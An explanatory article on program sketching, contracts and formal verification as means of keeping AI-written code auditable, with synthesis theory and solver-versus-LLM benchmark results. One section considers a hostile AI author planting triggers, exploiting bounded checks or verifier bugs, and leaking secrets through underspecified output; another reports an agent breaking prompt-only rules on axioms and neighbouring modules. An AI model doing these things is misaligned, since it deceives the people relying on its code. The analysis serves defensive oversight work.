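# Program sketching and human control of AI-written code

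## What program sketching is and how it differs from reviewing finished code

In program sketching, a person writes the structure of a program and leaves gaps for a machine to fill. The person also specifies what the finished program must do, and a checker tests the result against that specification. The method comes from program synthesis, the branch of computer science that tries to derive programs automatically from descriptions of their behavior. Armando Solar-Lezama of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a language and a tool for sketching, both named Sketch and intended for small but intricate routines such as ciphers and the inner loops of scientific programs.

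Language models now do much of the coding, and they produce code faster than people can read it. The usual safeguard is review, in which a person, sometimes with the help of tools, reads and tests the finished code before accepting it. In sketching, a person decides the shape of the program and what counts as correct before the machine writes anything. The subject here is whether sketching can keep AI-written software open to audit at the scale of real software.

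### A sketch, its specification and its filling

Solar-Lezama (2012), in *Program sketching*, gives a small example that contains all the parts. The task is to find the rightmost 0 in a row of bits and mark its position, so that 01010011 becomes 00000100. A programmer may half remember a trick that does this in three machine instructions: add some constant to the word, flip the bits, combine the results with a bitwise "and". The constants have slipped the programmer's mind, so the sketch leaves them out (the notation here is simplified):

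```
fast(x):   return ~(x + ??) & (x + ??)
```

Here `~` flips every bit and `&` keeps the bits that both sides share. The programmer then writes a second version that is slow and obvious, and requires the two to agree:

```
slow(x):   for each bit i, starting from the right:
               if bit i of x is 0, return a word with only bit i set
           return 0

required:  fast(x) == slow(x) for every x
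```

In less than a second the tool returns the filled version:

```
fast(x):   return ~(x + 0) & (x + 1)
```

It works on the example. Flipping the bits of 01010011 gives 10101100, adding 1 to 01010011 gives 01010100, and the third bit from the right is the only one that is 1 in both results.

The first function is the *sketch*, a partial program whose structure a person has written. Each `??` is a *hole*, a gap that a machine must fill. The holes here each take a single number, but a hole can be anything up to a whole function body. The slow function and the required equation together form the *specification*, a precise statement of what the finished program must do. The tool that found 0 and 1 is a *solver*, a program that searches systematically for values that satisfy a logical formula. It proposes constants, looks for an input on which they fail, adds that input to its constraints,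 and tries again. This loop is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS).

The specification is longer than the line of code it specifies, but it is easier to understand. Most programmers can see at a glance what `slow` does, but few could do the same for `~x & (x + 1)`. The check is limited, however, because Sketch tests inputs only up to a set size. In another of Solar-Lezama's examples, the reversal of a linked list, the reported run covered only lists of fewer than four elements.

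### Three ways to divide the work

In the *classic sketch*, a person writes the structure and a solver fills small gaps. These gaps can cover quite specific things the programmer doesn't know. In *The Sketching Approach to Program Synthesis*, Solar-Lezama describes a barrier, a piece of code that makes parallel threads wait for one another. The programmer knows four things each thread must do after checking in (reset a counter, flip a shared flag, wait on that flag, update a private copy of it) but not in which order or under what conditions. The sketch lists the four actions and leaves their order and conditions open. The programmer keeps control over strategy in a strict sense, because the solver can return only programs that the sketch allows.

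A *model-filled sketch* keeps the same division of labor but replaces the solver with a language model. In *ANPL* (Huang, Nan and colleagues, 2023), the user writes the flow of control and data in Python-like code and describes each hole in English. The model writes a function for each hole, and the system keeps the user's sketch fixed. When the output is wrong, the user can trace the values passing between holes to find the faulty hole, then reword its description, attach examples of correct input and output, or break the hole into a smaller sketch.

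Holes can now be much larger, since nobody has to enumerate the possible fillings. But a machine cannot check code against an English sentence, so ANPL checks it against examples, and a handful of examples covers only a little of what the code should do. That weakness comes from the specification and has little to do with the model, since a formal specification works the same way whoever fills the holes. In *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) gave sketches of distributed protocols and recursive functions, with formal specifications, to both symbolic solvers and language models, and mechanically checked the models' answers.

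The word "sketch" also covers work in which no person decides any part of the program. In *Sketch-and-Verify*, Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026) had a model list several strategies for a problem, write a sketch for each strategy with roughly four to eight holes, fill every sketch several times, and run the candidates to choose among them. This method searches more widely with a cheap model. It is relevant to whether models can fill holes, but not to human control, because the model also chose the structure.

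Under *fixed contracts*, people write the data types, the function signatures (names, inputs and outputs) and a contract for each function, and an AI agent writes the whole body together with a proof. A *contract* is the specification of one function. Its precondition says what callers must ensure beforehand, and its postcondition says what the function promises afterwards. The judge is a *verifier*, a tool such as Dafny, Verus, Lean or Rocq that accepts a program only with a machine-checked proof of its specification. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, assembled 43 multi-file Lean projects in this form. One of them is a bank ledger, and among its specifications is this one, put here in plainer notation:

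```
if    accountExists(id, ledger) is false
then  getBalance(id, createAccount(id, ledger)) is 0
```

The agent must write `createAccount` and the other functions, then replace the placeholder `sorry` with a proof that the statement holds for every account and every ledger. The statement is incomplete on its own. It would still hold if `createAccount` deleted every other customer's account, or if the ledger's `accountExists` always returned "true", because the statement's condition would then never apply. A person has to notice such gaps, and further specifications are needed to close them.

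This arrangement depends on the agent not changing the contracts. A *frozen component* is code, a contract or a proved library that the AI may use but not edit, and a mechanical check enforces this. Ye and colleagues' grader copies only the parts the agent may edit into a fresh copy of the project, which discards any other edits. It also rejects proofs that use axioms (statements taken as true without proof) from outside an approved list. The scripts in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), a similar test on smaller tasks, also prevent a model from changing the specification it has to meet.

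The definition requires a mechanical check because an agent can break rules that are only written in its prompt. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version of a proof-writing agent that worked under three rules. An automatic check enforced the rule against changing the specification, and that rule held through all 451 rounds. The rules against adding new axioms and breaking neighboring modules were only in the prompt, and the agent broke both. Sun, Fong and colleagues concluded that "rules without gates are only suggestions". What counts as "frozen" can also vary. In this project the executable code was frozen along with the contracts, and the agent wrote only proofs and intermediate specifications. The results are therefore evidence about machine-written proofs of existing code, not about letting an agent write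 the code.

### What remains to trust

A proof shifts trust from the code to the *trusted base*, which is everything that must be right for the proof to mean anything: the specification, the assumed facts, the verifier and the model of the machine. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes the trusted base for a collection of security software that AI agents wrote in SPARK, a subset of the Ada language designed for proof. The specification has to match the published standard, and the compiler has to translate the proved source faithfully. The proof does not cover the random-number source, the network code or the possibility that an attacker learns a secret by timing the program.

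The verifier also belongs on the list. Verus turns a program into logical queries and accepts it when a solver gives the right answer to each. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) notes that this solver has had dozens of bugs that could produce wrong answers, and proposes requiring a certificate for each answer and checking it with a small, separately proved program. No such remedy exists for the specification. Freezing it prevents an agent from changing it, but Philipp notes that a frozen specification can still be wrong.

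Reviewing finished code also has a trusted base, though people seldom write it down. It consists of the reviewer's attention, the reach of the tests and, increasingly, another model. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that a review model reads every internal pull request (a proposed change to shared code) at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and that more than 80% of developers' reactions to it are positive. That figure measures whether developers welcome the comments, not how many errors get through. Since the same Codex model both writes and reviews code there, it could plausibly miss some errors when writing the code and again when reviewing it.

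| | The person writes | The person reads | What must be trusted | When an error can be caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic sketch | Structure, holes, and tests or a slow reference program | The sketch and the specification; the filling is short enough to read too | The specification, the solver, the limit on input size | While the solver fills the holes |
| Model-filled sketch | Control and data flow, a description of each hole, examples | Values passing between holes, and some of the filled code | The examples, or a formal specification and its checker | When the filled program runs on the examples |
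| Fixed contracts | Data types, signatures, contracts | Contracts and the list of assumed facts | The whole trusted base | Before acceptance if a contract covers it, otherwise in testing or use |
| After-the-fact review | A request, perhaps some tests | The finished code, or a model's comments on it | The reviewer, the tests, any reviewing model | Only once the code exists |

### The case for sketching as oversight

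*Skeleton Coding* (Golatkar, Achille and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can say how many tests a program needs without knowing how it works inside. Its example is array indexing in NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. Someone who specified the indexing rules from outside would need a great many examples to cover the edge cases. Most of those cases follow from a single design decision, to treat an array as a regularly spaced view of a block of memory, and no input-output example can express that decision. Users who make the decision themselves don't have to dig it out of thousands of lines of the agent's code before they know whether the tests suffice. The paper names program sketching as a direct precedent, although the contracts in its experiments were informal comments that no verifier checked.

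*Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) makes the other argument, which is about whether people need to read the code. Formal proof used to take too much work for ordinary software. The seL4 operating-system kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and proving it correct took about 20 person-years. Language models are getting good at writing proofs. Their tendency to make things up does little harm here, because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. So a person could specify the properties that matter, let the AI produce both the code and the proof, and ignore the code, much as programmers today ignore the machine code compilers produce.

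The two arguments don't depend on each other. Kleppmann's proposal doesn't need a sketch, since a person could write one specification for the whole program and leave every structural decision to the machine. Golatkar and colleagues fix the structure but don't use proof. Fixed contracts combine a fixed structure with proof, which makes them the strongest candidate for large programs but also the most demanding for the person.

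*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes what the person's job might then look like. Hickey directed a small group of AI agents that produced a verified compiler and a processor design in five weeks, and no human reviewed any of the proofs. The agents had to supply a simplified restatement of each result, with a machine-checked proof that the original implies it, so a reader could underestimate what had been proved but never overestimate it. Hickey, who has spent much of a career on formal methods, presents the project as showing that such work is possible and does not claim that others could repeat it.

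### The case against

The objection is that this may only move the work from reading code to writing and reading specifications, which can be just as hard. According to *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay published at Imperial College London, a formal specification of a messy real-world application is often "significantly harder and longer" than the application. Such software also uses databases, caches and other people's libraries, which come with no specification to build on. *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), a Haskell for all blog post about generating programs from specification documents, likewise treats the belief that specifications are simpler than code as a misconception.

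Kleppmann grants that the challenge will move to defining the specification, but still counts this as progress because writing a specification is far easier than writing a proof by hand. Hickey also accepts that only the human can say whether a specification is what the human wants. Kleppmann and the critics disagree less than they seem to, and both can be right, because he compares the specification with the proof while they compare it with the program. The critics' comparison is the relevant one for oversight, since the alternative to reading a specification is reading the code. Even in that comparison, length is a poor measure, as the bit trick shows, because what matters is whether a person can spot an error in the specification by reading it.

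A reviewer sometimes can't see an error because the requirement it breaks was never written down. In Philipp's SPARK collection, an agent swapped two fields in the formula that derives encryption keys for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. Nobody had specified the order of the fields, so every proof still passed. The opening handshake with another program also succeeded, but the first encrypted packet failed. Solar-Lezama found that programmers writing sketches easily leave out an option the solution needs, and that a sketch with no solution can be harder to debug than an ordinary program.

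### What the evidence has to settle

Most of this dispute is empirical. The first question is how large a hole a machine can fill. If it can fill in only a pair of constants, people must still write nearly everything, and sketching has little to offer for AI-written code. People would have to write only the contracts and structure if a machine could fill in a whole module with its proof.

A check may also not mean what people take it to mean. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three questions behind the word "verified": whether the verifier accepted the proof, whether the proof refers to the intended specification at all, and whether that specification captures what the user wanted. In one example, the task is to return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result not be negative, so a program that returns 0 for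 the list 5, 3, 7 passes.

It is also unclear whether people can write sketches and contracts, and whether they can spot a bad specification more reliably than reviewers spot bad code. The approach may not scale to large programs either. A contract for a bank ledger fits in two lines, but a browser or a payment system would need thousands of contracts that agree with one another, and somebody would have to read them.

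## What the theory guarantees about a filled sketch

Filling a sketch means finding one set of hole values that works for every input. Let h stand for the values in the holes, x for an input, and φ(h, x) for the statement that the program with filling h meets its specification on x. The solver has to establish

```
∃h ∀x  φ(h, x)
```

which reads "there is an h such that, for every x, φ(h, x) is true". In the bit trick, h is the pair of missing constants, and φ(h, x) is the requirement that `fast(x)` equal `slow(x)`. *A Program Synthesis Primer* (2017) treats the hole as one more input to the program, an input that somebody sets once and for all. Solar-Lezama describes the same formula as a game. A friendly player picks h, an adversary picks x and tries to make the program fail, and the friendly player has to commit to h without seeing x. If the adversary had to move first, the friendly player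 could choose different constants for each input, which would be no use in a program.

### Why "exists, then for all" is hard

An ordinary constraint problem has only the "exists" part. Completing a Sudoku grid may take a long search, but anyone can check a completed grid in a minute. Problems whose solutions are quick to check make up the class NP. A proposed filling for a sketch has no such quick check in general, because checking it means showing that no input makes the program fail, which requires a second search inside the search for a filling.

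*Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006) works out the finite case, where the inputs and holes have a fixed number of bits and the program always stops after a limited number of steps. The tool translates the sketch and the specification into Boolean functions. A machine can then always find the formula's answer in principle, since there are only so many fillings and inputs. The difficulty is the number of combinations, because with 32-bit words the bit trick has 2^64 fillings and 2^32 inputs, and trying everything would take about 8 × 10^28 tests. The problem is Σ₂-complete, which means that it is one level above NP and as hard as any problem at that level.

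### CEGIS on a four-bit word

CEGIS avoids the nested search by alternating between two simpler searches. It proposes a filling by finding an h that works on the inputs collected so far, then checks it by looking for an input on which it fails. Each search has only an "exists" part, and fast solvers for such problems were already available.

The whole process fits on a page if words have four bits. The program must return a word that marks the rightmost zero of x. The sketch is `~(x + a) & (x + b)`, where a and b are the constants to fill in and sums wrap around at 16. Each constant can be anything from 0 to 15, so there are 256 possible fillings.

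Suppose the first input is 0000. Its rightmost zero is the last bit, so the program must return 0001. When x is 0, the sketch computes `~a & b`, and a bit of that result is 1 only where a has a 0 and b has a 1. So a must end in 0 and b must end in 1. Each of the other three bits of the result must be 0, so three of the four possible pairs of bits work in each position. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 fillings. The solver may pick any of them, such as a = 2 and b = 3.

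The checker then finds that this filling fails on 0001, where it returns 0100 instead of 0010. Adding 1 to a, which ends in 0, changes only its last bit. Adding 1 to b, which ends in 1, turns the last bit into 0 and carries a 1 into the next position. The result must have a 1 in that next position, so a and b must both have a 0 there, which the carry turns into a 1 in b. Nothing changes in the two positions further left, where three pairs of bits are still possible in each, leaving 3 × 3 = 9 fillings. The inputs 0011 and 0111 settle the third and fourth positions in the same way.

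| Input added | Required result | Fillings left | Which ones | Solver's next proposal | What the checker finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0001 | 27 | a ends in 0, b ends in 1, and no other position has 0 in a and 1 in b | a = 2, b = 3 | On 0001 it returns 0100, not 0010 |
| 0001 | 0010 | 9 | a = 0 with b = 1; a = 4 with b = 1 or 5; a = 8 with b = 1 or 9; a = 12 with b = 1, 5, 9 or 13 | a = 4, b = 5 | On 0011 it returns 1000, not 0100 |
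| 0011 | 0100 | 3 | a = 0 with b = 1; a = 8 with b = 1 or 9 | a = 8, b = 9 | On 0111 it returns 0000, not 1000 |
| 0111 | 1000 | 1 | a = 0 with b = 1 | a = 0, b = 1 | No failing input |

The surviving program is `~x & (x + 1)`. Four inputs were enough to rule out every other candidate, and the other twelve could not have ruled out any more.

Solar-Lezama calls the general version of this the bounded observation hypothesis. It is an empirical claim that, for most sketches, a few well-chosen inputs cover the common case and all the corner cases. In his benchmarks, the number of rounds grew roughly with the number of bits needed to count the candidate programs, though the fit was loose. The worst case was a sketch that adds two four-bit numbers by looking up the answer in a table whose entries are all blank. Each input reveals only one entry, so the solver needed as many rounds as there were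 inputs. When the hypothesis fails, the solver takes longer, but the answer is still right because the checker considers every input in its range before it accepts a filling.

If inputs have a size limit, the loop must also stop. Every failing input is new, so there can't be more rounds than inputs, and the tool ends with either a filling or a demonstration that none exists. Without a size limit, the loop may never stop. *Program Synthesis is Σ⁰₃-Complete* (Kim, 2024) illustrates this with a tiny language whose programs can set x to a fixed number and test whether y equals a fixed number. The task is to copy y into x. A program can handle any finite list of values with one test per value. But a program whose largest constant is C fails when y is C + 1, so no program in the language is correct. CEGIS keeps collecting counterexamples forever and never establishes that no solution exists.

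Kim proves that this problem is not specific to one algorithm. For a language with loops and unlimited inputs, checking a given program is Π⁰₂-complete and deciding whether any suitable program exists is Σ⁰₃-complete. The subscripts count alternating "exists" and "for all" quantifiers over unlimited ranges, and synthesis has one more than verification. Even with a perfect verifier that instantly judged any program, we could be sure of finding a suitable program only if one exists, and no method could always recognize that none does. If a sketch has a finite number of fillings, the perfect verifier could check them all one by one. But if the holes are whole function bodies, a long unsuccessful search may mean that the task is hard or that it is impossible, whether the search uses a language model or a solver.

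### Bounded checks and proofs for all inputs

Sketch makes its problems finite by imposing limits. By default, it tries integer inputs only from 0 to 31, as Solar-Lezama (2018) explains in *Introduction to Program Synthesis*. It also unrolls each loop, replacing it with a fixed number of copies of its body. After the last copy it inserts an assertion that always fails, so an input that needs more passes counts as an error. If Sketch ignored such inputs instead, the solver could "solve" a sketch by choosing constants that make its loops run past the limit.

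Despite the limits, the guarantee is absolute for the bit trick, because a machine word has a fixed number of bits and the check covers every possible word. For programs that do arithmetic, the check covers only some inputs, so a wrong filling can pass. Suppose a sketch returns `x & ??` and the specification requires it to return x. The filling 31 passes on every default input, but the program returns 0 when x is 32. Solar-Lezama checked most of his integer benchmarks only on inputs from 0 to 8. The fillings turned out to be correct in general, but he had to examine them by hand to know that, and sketching was supposed to replace that kind of after-the-fact review.

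A deductive verifier such as Dafny or Verus covers all inputs. For loops, it relies on an *invariant*, a fact that is true before the loop starts and stays true after each pass. In a loop that adds up a list, the invariant could be "the total equals the sum of the elements read so far". Both are zero at the start, and each pass keeps them equal. When the loop ends, it has read every element, so the total is the sum of the whole list, however long the list is.

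Someone still has to supply the invariant. Solar-Lezama points out that invariants can be much more complicated than the code, and that synthesizing everything a proof needs may be too hard when the program uses linked data structures or when the goal is to show that two different algorithms agree. A verifier can therefore reject a correct program for lack of a proof, and the programmer can't tell from the rejection alone whether the code is wrong or the proof is incomplete. When a language model fills the hole, it has to write the invariants as well as the code.

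In some systems, even a guarantee for "all inputs" is only a guarantee of partial correctness. Course notes from the University of Toronto define this to mean that if the precondition holds and the function halts, the postcondition holds on return. A function that never returns is therefore partially correct for any postcondition. Ruling that out requires a separate proof that the function always halts.

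### Freezing a component behind its contract

Verifiers usually check each function separately against its own contract, as the documentation of OpenJML, a verifier for Java, describes. At a call, the verifier proves that the called function's precondition holds and then relies on its postcondition without examining the body. Large programs would be impractical to verify if the verifier had to look inside every function at every call. The whole program is verified only when every function has passed against one consistent set of contracts.

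Two proofs are involved:

```
body:     for every argument allowed by the precondition,
          the body's result satisfies the postcondition

caller:   for every result that satisfies the postcondition,
          the caller meets its own contract
```

The caller's proof and the body's proof together establish that the caller meets its contract with this particular body. The caller's proof covers every result the postcondition allows, so it covers the results this body returns. Because it doesn't depend on the body itself, it still holds if someone substitutes another body that has been proved to meet the same contract. Singh, Singh and colleagues prove a version of this rule in *Modular Synthesis of Sketches using Models* for sketches in which both the caller and the function it calls contain holes. The solver can then fill the holes in each function separately. Without the rule, freezing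 a contract would achieve very little, because every caller would have to be proved again whenever the body changed.

Here is the rule at work on two functions. The first returns the whole-number square root r of n, and the second uses it to decide whether n is a perfect square:

```
root(n):      requires  n >= 0
              ensures   r >= 0  and  r*r <= n  and  n < (r+1)*(r+1)

isSquare(n):  requires  n >= 0
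              ensures   the answer is true exactly when n is a perfect square
              body:     r = root(n)
                        return r*r == n
```

If `isSquare` returns true, then n equals r*r and is a perfect square. Conversely, suppose n is k*k for some non-negative k. The contract gives r*r <= k*k, so r is at most k. It also gives k*k < (r+1)*(r+1), so k is less than r + 1. Hence r equals k, and `isSquare` returns true. The proof doesn't depend on how `root` finds its result. An AI agent could write `root` to count up from zero and later rewrite it to use repeated halving, and nobody would need to look at `isSquare` again.

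Without the last condition, n < (r+1)*(r+1), a body that always returns 0 meets the weaker contract, and `isSquare(9)` compares 0 with 9 and returns false. The verifier catches this indirectly, because it can no longer prove `isSquare`. But the contract of `isSquare` might also be too weak, requiring only that "if the answer is true, n is a perfect square". A hurried reader could mistake that for the full requirement. Both functions then pass verification, even though `isSquare(9)` still returns false.

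A contract can be adequate for one caller but far too weak for the whole system. To synthesize code that differentiates polynomials, Singh and colleagues needed to assume only that the order of factors in a multiplication doesn't matter and that anything times zero is zero. A function that always returns 0 has both properties, so they also had to require that the multiplication routine compute the actual product.

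Contracts can also err in the other direction, by guaranteeing something impossible. *Static coverage in deductive software verification* gives a Dafny example in which the contract of a function `Find` guarantees a position strictly between two given positions. The caller passes 0 and 1, which have no whole number between them. The verifier still assumes the guarantee holds, and since anything follows from a contradiction, it can prove that an element of the list 42, 43 equals 45. Verifying a body for `Find` would have exposed the mistake, because no body can satisfy this contract, but `Find` had only a contract marked as an axiom. A frozen component whose contract is assumed without proof belongs in the trusted base, along with everything proved from it.

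### When the author is hostile

People who want to use AI-written code may also worry that the system that wrote it is working against them. Proof is most attractive here, because the verifier's verdict on a program and its proof doesn't depend on who wrote them. Suppose an AI agent hid a trigger in `isSquare` so that it gave the wrong answer for one particular 64-bit number. A million random tests would have about one chance in 18 trillion of hitting that number, and a reviewer might well miss the trigger too. With the strong contract, no valid proof of the program exists, so a sound verifier has to reject it, even if nobody had thought of triggers beforehand. The same is true of attacks nobody has invented yet, as long as they work by making the program do something its contract forbids.

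That argument is correct, but only if the check covers all inputs. If the check stops at 31, a hostile author who knows this can deliberately make the program go wrong at 32, whereas a solver would do so only by accident. Solar-Lezama's good experience with small ranges is evidence about accidental errors, but very weak evidence about deliberate ones. Bugs in the verifier also matter more with a hostile author, who can look for them, while an honest mistake will rarely coincide with one.

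The larger limit concerns what the specification leaves open. In the game described earlier, a friendly player chose the filling. If the author is hostile, that player has become a second adversary, and a person who wants some property Q can rely on it only if

```
∀f  ( Spec(f) → Q(f) )
```

that is, only if every program f that meets the specification also has the property Q. The person is now in the position of `isSquare` calling `root`, with nothing to go on except the contract. If a single program meets the specification and lacks Q, the author can submit that program together with a perfectly valid proof.

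Even a solver, which has no intentions, can fill a sketch in unexpected ways. Solar-Lezama and colleagues used one to complete a routine that counts the 1s in a word. The textbook version shifts the word by 1, 2, 4 and then 8 places. The solver's version shifted by 1, 2, 8 and then 4, and worked just as well. Singh and colleagues found a more troublesome case, involving counterexamples that relied on the contract of another function. The solver could change its constants so that the contract's assumption no longer held for a given counterexample, which made that counterexample useless. The checker still prevented a wrong result, but the loop could take exponentially many rounds to finish.

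If a specification doesn't constrain a program's result, a verifier accepts any result. *Specifications*, a chapter of the Dafny manual, explains that a function without a postcondition gets the default `ensures true`, which every result satisfies. Dafny (2023) gives the example of a binary search with no postcondition. The verifier accepts the search after confirming that it never reads outside the array, and would still accept it if someone changed what it returns.

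That omission is easy to see. A more realistic one might look like this, in a function that ranks the bids in an auction:

```
rank(bids):   ensures  the result contains exactly the bids it was given
              ensures  no bid has a higher price than the bid before it
```

This description of sorting by price omits the order of bids with equal prices, though most people would accept it as complete. An author who wants to favor one company can make it win every tie by placing its bid ahead of all equal bids, and both conditions still hold. The proof is sound, and tests with different prices show nothing unusual. Tests with tied prices show an order that the specification permits, so nobody has grounds to call it an error.

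The same freedom can leak information from the program. Ten tied bids can appear in more than 3.6 million orders, so if the function can read a secret, such as an encryption key, the order it chooses can encode 21 bits of that secret. This is awkward to forbid because the requirement "the order does not depend on the key" compares two runs of the program with different keys. Kim notes that such requirements, which logicians call hyperproperties, don't fit a formula that calls the program only once. They don't fit an ordinary contract either, because it also describes a single call.

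The contract can partly fix this by also requiring equal bids to appear in order of arrival, which leaves only one acceptable result for each input. A solver can look for leftover freedom by searching for an input and two different results that the specification allows. For the original `rank`, it would return a pair of tied bids. This search involves only "exists" and no "for all", so it is no harder in kind than a single step of CEGIS. The search can't detect freedom in anything the specification never mentions, such as how long the function takes or whether it sends data over a network.

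The structure of a sketch closes some gaps in the specification. Suppose the specification of the four-bit example omitted the word 1111, which has no zero to mark. An author who writes the whole function could then return any of sixteen values for that word. In the sketch with two missing constants, the inputs 0000, 0001, 0011 and 0111 already exclude every filling but one, which returns 0000 for 1111. Restricting a hole to a number also prevents whoever fills it from adding code that opens a network connection. Both protections weaken as the holes grow. When the hole is an entire function body, the contract and any limits people place on what the code may access have to exclude everything the person would object to.

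## Tests of solvers and language models at filling small holes

Hole size is easiest to measure in the original version of Sketch, where each hole was a number and its size was the number of bits the solver had to find.

### The original solver

Solar-Lezama and colleagues tested the 2006 system on short routines from cryptography, networking and bit manipulation, leaving the constants blank. They used a 1.3 GHz Pentium 3, so the growth in running times matters more than their absolute values.

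| Program | Input bits | Unknown bits | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity (is the number of 1s odd?) | 8 | 45 | 0.03 seconds |
| Parity | 32 | 45 | 55 seconds |
| Counting the 1s in a word | 8 | 109 | 1.2 seconds |
| Counting the 1s in a word | 16 | 173 | 17 minutes |
| Logarithm to base 2 | 8 | 173 | 1.2 seconds |
| Logarithm to base 2 | 16 | 301 | 71 seconds |
| Logarithm to base 2 | 24 | 429 | 17 minutes |
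| Reversing the bits of a word | 64 | 522 | 99 seconds |
| Error-detecting checksum | 32 | 8,192 | 14 minutes |

Within a single program, solving time rises steeply with the number of unknown bits, but far more slowly than the number of possible fillings. Going from 301 to 429 unknown bits in the logarithm program multiplied the possible fillings by 2^128 and the solving time by 14. Across programs, the number of unknown bits is a very poor predictor of solving time. The 16-bit counting program and the 8-bit logarithm both have 173, but the counting program took 17 minutes and the logarithm about a second. The checksum has 8,192 and finished sooner than the counting program, because its unknowns are entries in lookup tables that hardly affect one another, so the solver can solve for them more or less separately. Input width also matters: widening the parity program's input raised the time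 from 0.03 to 55 seconds, although the number of unknown bits stayed at 45.

The largest case was a round of AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data. Fast versions of AES replace most of the arithmetic with table lookups, and a programmer normally has to work out the algebra that generates the tables. Solar-Lezama and colleagues wrote the lookups and left the tables blank, creating a hole of 1,024 entries, or 32,768 bits in total. The solver needed 655 iterations of CEGIS, spending 13 minutes proposing tables and 66 minutes checking them. The finished cipher ran within 10% of the speed of a hand-tuned version from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and more than 900 times faster than the specification. The solver compared the round with its specification on every possible input, so nobody had to check the 1,024 entries by reading them, which would not have been practical.

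Hints from the programmer can also make the solver much faster. In a separate set of runs, the solver took 27 minutes to complete the 16-bit counting program without hints. Each pass of the program's loop shifts the word by some distance and uses two masks, constants that select certain bits. When the programmer specified that both masks in a pass were the same, the solver took three minutes. It took 22 seconds when the programmer instead specified that the shift starts at 1 and grows by an unknown factor on each pass. A programmer who knows the strategy but not the constants can write hints like these.

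### Sketches in ordinary Java

*JSketch* (Jeon, Qiu and colleagues, 2015) brought sketching to Java by translating each Java sketch into the Sketch language, which has no classes or inheritance. The tool represents every object as a record with the fields of all the classes in the program, plus a number that identifies the object's own class. Each method call becomes a function that uses this number to pick the right version of the method. The solver also needs code for any library the sketch uses, so the team supplied Sketch versions of a dozen collection and text classes, some written by hand. JSketch didn't support exceptions, concurrency, packages or access control.

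Its largest inputs had 117 classes and 4,372 lines, and the solver finished them in about two minutes. Another program had generated those inputs to build simplified models of two application frameworks, so they are evidence of what the solver can handle but don't show that people can write sketches of that size.

Jeon and colleagues used only examples to specify a recognizer for words that start with "c", continue with one or more letters "a" or "d", and end with "r". With examples of up to four letters, the solver built the right recognizer. After they removed the four-letter examples, it built one that accepted only three-letter words, and nothing in the run signaled a problem. They describe detecting such gaps as an open research challenge. Allowing the recognizer too few internal states was a mistake that was easier to notice, but the solver ran for more than half an hour before it failed.

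### Language models against symbolic tools

In March 2026, Egolf and colleagues tested language models and symbolic tools on the same problems. Symbolic tools, such as the Sketch solver, search by logic or systematic enumeration. The researchers chose a leading one for each of four kinds of problem and gave it 10 minutes per problem, or 15 for recursive functions. OpenAI's GPT-5, at a medium reasoning setting, got one query per problem within the same time limit. Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, could be queried repeatedly until time ran out, but always with the same prompt and no feedback on why an answer had failed.

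| Kind of problem | Problems | Symbolic tool | Solved by the tool | Solved by GPT-5 | Solved by Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed protocols, from sketches | 171 | PolySemist | 140 | 136 | 102 |
| Recursive functions, from sketches | 42 | Cataclyst | 41 | 41 | 39 |
| Reactive synthesis | 433 | ltlsynt | 396 | 229 | 50 |
| Syntax-guided synthesis | 148 | cvc5 | 137 | 143 | 96 |

A distributed protocol is a set of rules by which several computers coordinate. The 171 sketches came from seven protocols written in TLA+, a language for describing such systems, and each sketch lacked expressions in one or two of the protocol's steps. The missing expressions determine when a step may happen, what it changes, or both. Each hole came with a *grammar*, rules for which variables and operations its filling may use. The holes were small, with GPT-5's solutions averaging about 70 tokens (words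 or pieces of words).

PolySemist led narrowly, but the two methods solved different sets of problems. GPT-5 solved 16 that PolySemist missed, and PolySemist solved 20 that GPT-5 missed, so together they would have solved 156. Egolf and colleagues suggest running both in parallel. The person would keep the same control, because the same checks apply to a filling from either source.

Those checks are essential for GPT-5, because in 33 of its 35 failures it returned a filling for which the checker found a counterexample. Without a checker, a GPT-5 user would have received a wrong expression for about one sketch in five. The checker explores the protocol only for fixed values of settings such as the number of computers, so a filling that passes could still fail in a larger network.

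Qwen wasted many of its attempts on repeated answers. Fewer than half of the 16,824 answers it gave on the protocols were distinct. A solver running CEGIS never proposes a failed filling again.

The recursive functions, which handle lists and trees, were easier for every system tested, and Qwen usually succeeded on its first attempt. This is weaker evidence about sketching than it appears, because Egolf and colleagues gave the models the sketches but didn't check whether the answers followed them. They reasoned that sketches in this domain mainly help Cataclyst search. GPT-5's score of 41 therefore shows that it can write a short recursive function to a formal specification with a sketch as a hint, but not that it kept to a structure somebody else had chosen. Egolf and colleagues also checked the answers against the specification by searching for counterexamples, not by proving them correct.

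The other two kinds of problem have no partly written program. In reactive synthesis, the task is to build a controller that meets its requirements over time, whatever inputs arrive. ltlsynt won easily, although the checker ran out of time on 42 of its 396 solutions. GPT-5 used up its output allowance on 72 problems without answering. In syntax-guided synthesis, the task is to find an expression that satisfies a specification and, where the problem includes a grammar, follows it. GPT-5 did slightly better than cvc5 but took much longer.

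### What a grammar does for the person in control

Egolf and colleagues reran the protocol sketches with the grammars removed from both the prompt and the check. GPT-5 solved 149, up from 136 and past PolySemist's 140, and Qwen solved 133, up from 102. Many of Qwen's earlier answers had broken the grammar, but none of GPT-5's had, so grammar violations can't explain GPT-5's gain. It may have found correct fillings that the grammars excluded, or it may have reasoned better without the extra rules. With only one query per sketch, some of its 13 additional solutions could also be due to luck.

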